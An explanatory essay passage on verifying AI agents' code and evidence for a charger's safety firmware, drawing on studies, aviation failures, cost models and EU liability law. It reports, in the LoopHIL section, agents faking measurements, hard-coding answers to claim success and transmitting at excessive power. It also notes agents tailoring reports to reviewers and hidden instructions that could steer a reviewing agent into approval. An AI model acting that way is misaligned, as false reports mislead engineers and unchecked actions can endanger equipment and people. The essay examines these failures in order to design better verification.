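An agent that runs the test bench may also report the measurements. In *LoopHIL*, Shah, Sara and colleagues (2026) gave six models access to real radio equipment and asked them to set up wireless links. Such links are hard to check from the code alone. For example, a timer that is wrong by half a percent causes no error on the transmitting device, but the receiver rejects the messages it receives.

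The models completed 13 of 24 runs with ordinary command-line access to the equipment, and 19 of 24 with a system that gave them ready-made tools, summarised the measurements and identified the device at fault. On the hardest task, the number of models that succeeded rose from one to five. Each model tried each task only once under each condition, so the exact rates are uncertain.

The two smallest models reported success without supporting measurements in seven of the ordinary runs and four of the assisted ones. In some of these cases, the agent had typed the expected answer into the program or generated a "measurement" in software. Shah and colleagues detected this by decoding the recorded radio signals themselves. The charger's test rig should file its timings directly, as Nidus does with test results.

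Agents can also misuse real equipment. In the ordinary runs of one task, models transmitted at up to about 80 times the requested power (19 decibels above it). The assisted runs stayed at the requested power because software checked each command before it reached the transmitter. A charger rig would need similar limits on voltage and current, enforced outside the agent's control.

### When the sensor moves to another pin

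Suppose the company notices that the new board moves the sensor to the fifth input, and the agent updates the firmware to match. Under the rules on stale evidence, each record remains valid only if nothing it depends on has changed.

| Evidence | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of CHG-1 and CHG-2 | Survives | The rules don't depend on which pin the sensor uses |
| Thermistor datasheet and supplier record | Survives | The part is the same |
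| Proof that `decide` meets its contract | Survives if the proved code is unchanged | The function receives a temperature, whichever pin it came from |
| Rule checks and the engineer's review of the board | Stale | They describe the old layout |
| Firmware build and pin-map check | Stale | The new firmware reads a different input |
| Hardware-in-the-loop tests and timed shut-offs | Stale | They used the old board and firmware |
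| Measurements of sensor accuracy | Unknown | Nobody recorded whether they depend on the input |

The company also has to rewire the test rig and confirm that a snapped wire still gives a reading below −30 °C, because the firmware relies on that.

The last row is easy to get wrong because the accuracy can change even though the sensor and its resistor are the same. Many processors use a single converter that measures each input in turn, and some charge left from one measurement can disturb the next. If the temperature sensor is on the fifth input and the converter measures it straight after the battery voltage, the temperature reading might shift by a few degrees as the battery charges. Nobody listed the order of the inputs as a dependency because it caused no trouble on the old board.

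Under Koch's rule for incomplete lists of dependencies, the company has to treat the accuracy measurements as stale, even though they may still be valid. Repeating them might take a day, while wrongly assuming they are valid could put thousands of chargers with inaccurate temperature readings into people's homes. If the company records the input order this time, it will know whether the next board revision requires the same test.

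## How does acceptance on evidence fail, and what does it cost?

Even a complete evidence bundle has to convince a reviewer. At the charger company, the reviewer might be a busy engineer who has approved forty similar bundles this month and never found a problem.

### How many faults reviewers find

Even careful reviewers miss many faults. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which developers reviewed small programs with planted faults, such as a stopwatch and a to-do list. Developers working without help found a median of half the faults. Others started from a ChatGPT review that had already identified 42% of the faults on average, and their final reviews also identified a median of half. They mostly looked where ChatGPT had commented. The experiment used only 24 reviews per condition and an old version of ChatGPT, but it is another reason for engineers to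 finish their own review before opening an agent's.

Reviewers can also be more likely to miss a fault when its file comes late in a change. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, asked 106 developers to review a change spread over five files. One planted fault was a discount rule that skipped membership level 2 when it should have covered levels 2 to 4. The odds of finding it were 64% lower when its file came last than when it came first. If half the reviewers would catch the fault in the first file, only about a quarter would catch it in the last. Position made no difference to whether reviewers found the other planted fault, a missing instruction in code for shipping rates.

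Reviewers also give each file less attention as a change grows. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, examined 330,343 changes to public projects. Each extra file lowered the odds that any given file would receive a comment by about 8.7%, so ten extra files would lower them by about 60%. Changes of around ten files had the lowest rate of later bug fixes, so keeping changes tiny isn't the solution either. Files with more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later. This may be because difficult files attract both comments and bugs, but the number of comments is still poor evidence of a thorough review.

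Reviewers are better at finding some kinds of fault than others. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which most of the defects reviewers found made code harder to understand or change but didn't affect what the program visibly did. Finding such defects is valuable in code that people will maintain for years, but an engineer approving shut-off firmware is mainly worried about faults that affect what it does. Mandatory review doesn't stop every serious fault. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) identified 239 security defects that had escaped review in Chromium OS, an operating system.

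### How reviewers treat agents' changes

Developers say they review changes from AI agents more strictly than changes from people. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, and 61.1% said they required more evidence for AI-written changes. If doubts remained at the end of a review, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, while 19.4% would block one written by a person.

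*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 changes that agents had submitted to public projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Projects differ a lot, so it is fairer to compare agents and people only in projects that had changes from both. In those projects, 71% of agents' changes received a review, compared with 65% of people's. But people alone reviewed only 8% of the reviewed agent changes, against 25% of the reviewed human ones, and AI tools did much of the rest. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool. The higher review rate therefore doesn't show that agents' changes were checked better.

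Reviewers may also relax with experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent changes over seven months. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and their comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of their reviews. In the same projects, approval of human changes fell. The agents may have improved, which would justify the extra approvals, and the researchers had no measure of code quality to rule this out. But the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which looks more like habit.

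Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and flagging long runs of approvals. The charger company could also test its reviewers, much as airport security systems test screeners by adding fictional weapons to X-ray images. It could occasionally put a change with a known fault in the review queue, and make sure that the change never reaches the product whatever the reviewer decides. It could then estimate how many faults its reviewers catch.

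Whether code is labelled as human or AI work may matter less than how difficult the code is. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Singh and other researchers asked 385 developers whether to accept a revision. The label made no statistically supported difference, but developers accepted more wrong revisions when the code was more complex. Reviewing AI code also seems to take somewhat more effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds.

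### Should anyone still read the code?

In July 2026 Robert C. Martin, who wrote *Clean Code*, a well-known book on readable programs, announced a strategy of reading none of his agents' code and relying instead on tests, mutation testing and quality metrics. In *Releasing AI-generated software*, Seemann (2026) first wondered how anyone could know that unread code was correct, then conceded that reading code had never guaranteed correctness either. On this view, a process run by agents only has to let through fewer faults than one run by people. Seemann sees no inherent barrier to that but doesn't claim that anyone has achieved it.

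Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, goes further and proposes that independent agents review routine changes, while people review only high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code. Developers at large companies spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and they can't keep up with agents. When they face hundreds of plausible lines and a list of passing tests, they approve the change because real scrutiny would take too long. The charger's shut-off firmware would probably still get a human reviewer under this proposal.

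The studies of attention support much of this diagnosis, but the proposed solution looks weaker. Monperrus would guard against missed faults by requiring several agents to agree, but different models often make the same mistakes. An attacker can also hide instructions in the code that tell a reviewing agent to approve it. Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has fully solved this problem.

The best argument for reading the code is that it can catch what the other evidence misses. A test checks what somebody thought to check, but an engineer reading the firmware might notice `resume_charging` and ask why it is there. Reading and testing also tend to miss different faults, as the railway-signalling experiment showed, and METR's maintainers rejected many changes that had passed their tests. And if chargers start failing in customers' homes, somebody will need to understand the code quickly.

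Evidence-centred inspection, in which people examine selected signals instead of everything, can miss faults. To catch them after release, Aleti and colleagues propose treating released code as provisional and having agents monitor how it behaves in use. This could work well for a website, but a bedside charger may have no internet connection, and smoke could be the first sign of a fault.

The choice can differ between parts of the program. The code that decides when to cut the charger's current might be a hundred lines long, which is short enough for an engineer to read slowly. Good test results are probably enough for the code that controls the indicator lights. This division is safe only if the rest of the firmware can't interfere with the critical hundred lines, so somebody has to check that too.

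### The Nimrod safety case

An organisation can produce many safety documents without using them to look for danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of Nimrod XV230 describes in detail how this happened.

The manufacturer BAE Systems, a project team at the Ministry of Defence, and the independent adviser QinetiQ worked on the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005. When BAE presented its part as finished, it had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", and it didn't make the extent of this clear to the ministry. QinetiQ supported the sign-off without having read BAE's reports. The ministry's team later rated the fire risk from a very hot air duct near the fuel system as tolerable. Haddon-Cave concluded that this duct had most probably ignited the fuel.

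On paper, the Nimrod's safety case had a list of hazards, an analysis and an independent adviser's support. But the people involved believed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years, so they treated the open hazards as unfinished paperwork. After forty good bundles, the charger company's engineer could easily read "not verified: corroded connector" the same way.

Haddon-Cave recommended calling these documents "risk cases", to remind people that they were looking for risks. He also said they should be short, easy to understand, and written by the organisation responsible for the equipment instead of by contractors.

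### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading. MCAS worked as Boeing had designed it. The fatal mistakes were in the design and in assumptions about how quickly pilots would react, so testing the software against its requirements could not have been enough.

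During development, Boeing greatly increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail surface. A review panel from the FAA, NASA and other countries' aviation authorities found that Boeing had not updated its certification documents to reflect the changes, so some of them described an earlier design. The information was also so scattered that the FAA couldn't easily see what MCAS did or how it could fail.

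The checking had also lost some of its independence. The FAA delegates much of its certification work to employees of the manufacturer, who act for the agency while the manufacturer pays them. In 2020 a committee of the US House of Representatives criticised how far this delegation had gone, citing an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. The employees doing the FAA's work had the technical knowledge for it, but they lacked the managerial and financial independence that IEEE 1012 describes. A US law passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the people manufacturers choose for this role.

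A person under pressure can at least complain to someone outside the project, but if the project manager controls a verifying agent, nobody else may learn that it objected.

### Convincing documents at almost no cost

A thorough report used to be some evidence of thorough work, because writing one took time and knowledge. Suppose careful teams produce a thorough-looking report 90% of the time and careless teams 20% of the time. A manager who starts out thinking that a team is equally likely to be careful or careless, and then sees such a report, should raise the chance that the team is careful to

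0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 82%

If agents let both kinds of team produce the report 99% of the time, the chance stays at 50%. The report may be better written than before, but its existence no longer helps distinguish the teams.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a longer account of the agent's reasoning takes more time to read without adding a way to tell whether the work is correct. Complete logs can also bury the important event among thousands of lines.

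Agents can also learn what reviewers like to see. If the charger company sends back a bundle because it doesn't mention corrosion, the next bundle will probably have a paragraph on corrosion, whether or not anyone has tested a corroded connector.

### Recording doubts and repeating tests

People who write assurance cases have proposed ways to stop them from becoming one-sided. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, has argued that writers should try to show that the system is unsafe. In eliminative argumentation, a method from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, writers list reasons to doubt each claim and become more confident in it as they remove those doubts. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 also has writers record such doubts, called defeaters, and how they resolved them.

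For the claim that the charger stops within 100 ms of losing the temperature signal, the list might begin like this.

| Doubt | What would remove it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The tests may have used the old circuit board | Compare the board revision in the test log with the one in production | Removed |
| The timer on the test rig may run slow | Check it against a calibrated instrument | Removed |
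| A loose wire may lose contact for only a few milliseconds at a time | Interrupt the signal repeatedly and measure the current | Open |

A reader can see immediately that the third row still needs work. An ordinary safety case might omit it. But a team can fill such a table with easy doubts and dismiss them all, so someone who doesn't need the release to succeed should be able to add doubts and refuse to close them. An agent could help by raising objections. No controlled trial seems to have tested whether the method helps people find more hazards.

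The other reply is to repeat the tests. A build server can rerun every software test on the exact firmware file overnight, so nobody has to trust the old log. Bench tests take more work, but the company can repeat a random sample. Suppose a bundle contains 200 bench measurements and ten of them are false. Repeating 20 gives about a 66% chance of picking at least one of the ten, and repeating 45 gives about 93%.

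Repetition mainly guards against fabricated, mistaken and outdated records. It won't reveal intermittent contact if the original test never checked for it.

In *Model-Based Agentic Software Engineering*, Davis (2026) proposes keeping only the smallest description that answers a given engineering question, turning settled rules into automatic checks, and leaving uncertain matters for people to decide. This would give the engineer less to read.

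### What it costs

In *Agile V*, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) had agents write the requirements, code, tests and audit documents for a program that automates hardware tests. The program had about 500 lines of code, eight requirements and 54 tests. Each of two rounds of work took six prompts and cost about $600, nearly all of it for four hours of an engineer's time. According to a standard cost model, the same job done by people would cost $15,600. They therefore estimate that their method is 25 times cheaper, or 10 to 50 times under other assumptions.

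The figure of 25 counts only one of the two rounds. With both included, the saving against the model's estimate falls to a factor of about 13. Koch and Wellbrock also leave out the 8 to 16 hours they expect a team to spend learning the method. Including those hours reduces the saving on a first project to a factor of roughly four to six. This would still be a large saving, but no human team did the job for comparison.

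The quality of the evidence is also unclear. Koch and Wellbrock evaluated their own method, and they did no mutation testing and did not measure branch coverage. The program passed all its requirement tests in the first round, but the test suite was narrower then. In the second round, the verifying agent reported ten problems, six of them major. Some came from the new changes, and others were gaps in the program's input checking. No outside auditor has assessed the six kinds of audit document the agents produced.

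*Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (Davis, Amusuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger project. One author, a software engineering professor, spent 12 weeks using agents to build a system that makes teaching documents accessible to people with disabilities. The professor read almost none of the code. The project produced 420,000 lines of product code and cost about $60,000, of which $50,000 was salary.

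It also produced 1.16 million lines of tests, analysis tools, documentation and instructions for agents, 2.75 times as much as the product. Many of these checks were responses to particular failures. At first, for example, the professor had a team of agents inspect the codebase for violations of its architecture. These inspections were expensive, gave inconsistent results and didn't stop the structure from drifting. The professor then had the components and their boundaries written down in a form that ordinary software could check, and gradually replaced the agents with fixed analyses.

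The project ended with a working system, which the professor used to process slide decks for about a dollar each. But users reported documents that had lost some of their meaning and still passed the accessibility checkers, so the professor had to build better checks. Davis and colleagues don't report how often faults reached users, and they had no comparison project. They predict that, as agents produce more code, teams that rely on review will let more defects through, while teams that rely on automatic controls won't. Nobody has tested this yet. They also report that the professor's obsessive use of the tools led to physical strain and less attention to personal relationships.

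Older evidence on whether independent checking is worth the money is mixed. In the 1980s, researchers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center added independent verification and validation to two medium-sized projects and compared them with two similar earlier ones. They found that it neither helped the process nor improved the product, but four projects are too few to show that independent verification is useless. Later studies of NASA's programme by James Dabney and others estimated a positive return. Those estimates depend on what it would have cost to fix the same faults later, which nobody could observe. NASA's continued use of independent verification doesn't prove that it is worth the money.

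A rough formula shows what a company would need to know. Let p be the chance that the product has a serious fault, d the chance that a check finds it, and L the loss if the fault gets through. The check costs C. It also wrongly blocks a share f of good products, and each such delay costs D. The expected benefit of the check is

p × d × L − C − (1 − p) × f × D

Suppose 5% of firmware versions have a serious fault that would lead to a $2 million recall. A check costs $5,000 per version and finds half of these faults, but it also blocks half of the good versions, at $2,000 each (Sion and April's strict rule blocked about that share). The average net benefit is $50,000 − $5,000 − $950, or about $44,000 per version. For a toy with a blinking light, where the worst fault might cost $10,000, the same check would lose about $5,700 per version.

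Companies can usually estimate the costs, but they know much less about p, d and f for agents' work. Apparently no trial has assigned some teams to full evidence bundles and others to ordinary review, then counted the faults that reached users. Even for airliner software, which has a very good safety record, nobody knows how much of that record is due to DO-178C and how much to cautious designers, experienced companies and backup systems.

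### Who signs?

In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29.3% of developers chose unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written change, and 14.6% chose it for a human-written one. Reviewers want to know who can explain the code and who will repair it later.

Courts will also want a person or company to answer for the failure. Seemann imagines a developer blaming the model for a bug and a judge replying, "I can't send an LLM to prison, but I *can* sentence you". Prison is unlikely for an honest mistake. The Volkswagen engineer James Liang was sentenced to 40 months in prison in the United States in 2017, but for helping to cheat emissions tests. A developer is more likely to lose their job, or the company to face a long lawsuit.

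A signature can also protect an organisation by shifting blame to the signer. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. An engineer given ten minutes to approve 20,000 lines of firmware is in that position.

To avoid this, the sign-off should state what the person checked. The charger's engineer might sign a statement such as "I read the code that cuts the current and watched the shut-off tests on version 1.4. I relied on the laboratory for the timing." The engineer also needs enough time to make these checks and the authority to refuse to sign, even if the company has promised to ship on Friday.

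### What the EU's new liability rules change

The revised EU Product Liability Directive came into force on 8 December 2024. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. The 1985 directive still applies to earlier products.

An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. The new directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that a software update under its control introduces after the sale. If an agent writes an update that breaks the charger's shut-off, the company can't escape liability by showing that the charger was safe when it left the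 factory.

The rules on disclosure affect evidence bundles most directly. Someone who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court may also require the company to make the evidence easy to understand, so handing over 600,000 lines of logs might not be enough.

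If the company doesn't disclose the evidence it has, the court presumes that the product was defective, and the company has to prove otherwise. The court can also presume a defect or its link to the damage when technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, but the injured person must still show that the defect or the link is likely.

Suppose a charger with firmware 1.4 catches fire and its owner sues. If the company has timed shut-off tests tied to that version, it can show them to the court. A disclosure order covers only evidence at the company's disposal, so the company can't disclose tests that nobody ran. If it has only an agent's statement that everything passed, it will struggle to rebut a presumption that the charger was defective.

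Disclosure may discourage companies from recording doubts. A line such as "Does not detect a corroded connector" would be very useful to the owner's lawyer, so the company's lawyers might prefer that engineers didn't write it. Leaving it out gives limited protection, though, because the owner doesn't have to prove that the company knew about the defect. The omission also makes it less likely that anybody will test the connector before the charger goes on sale.
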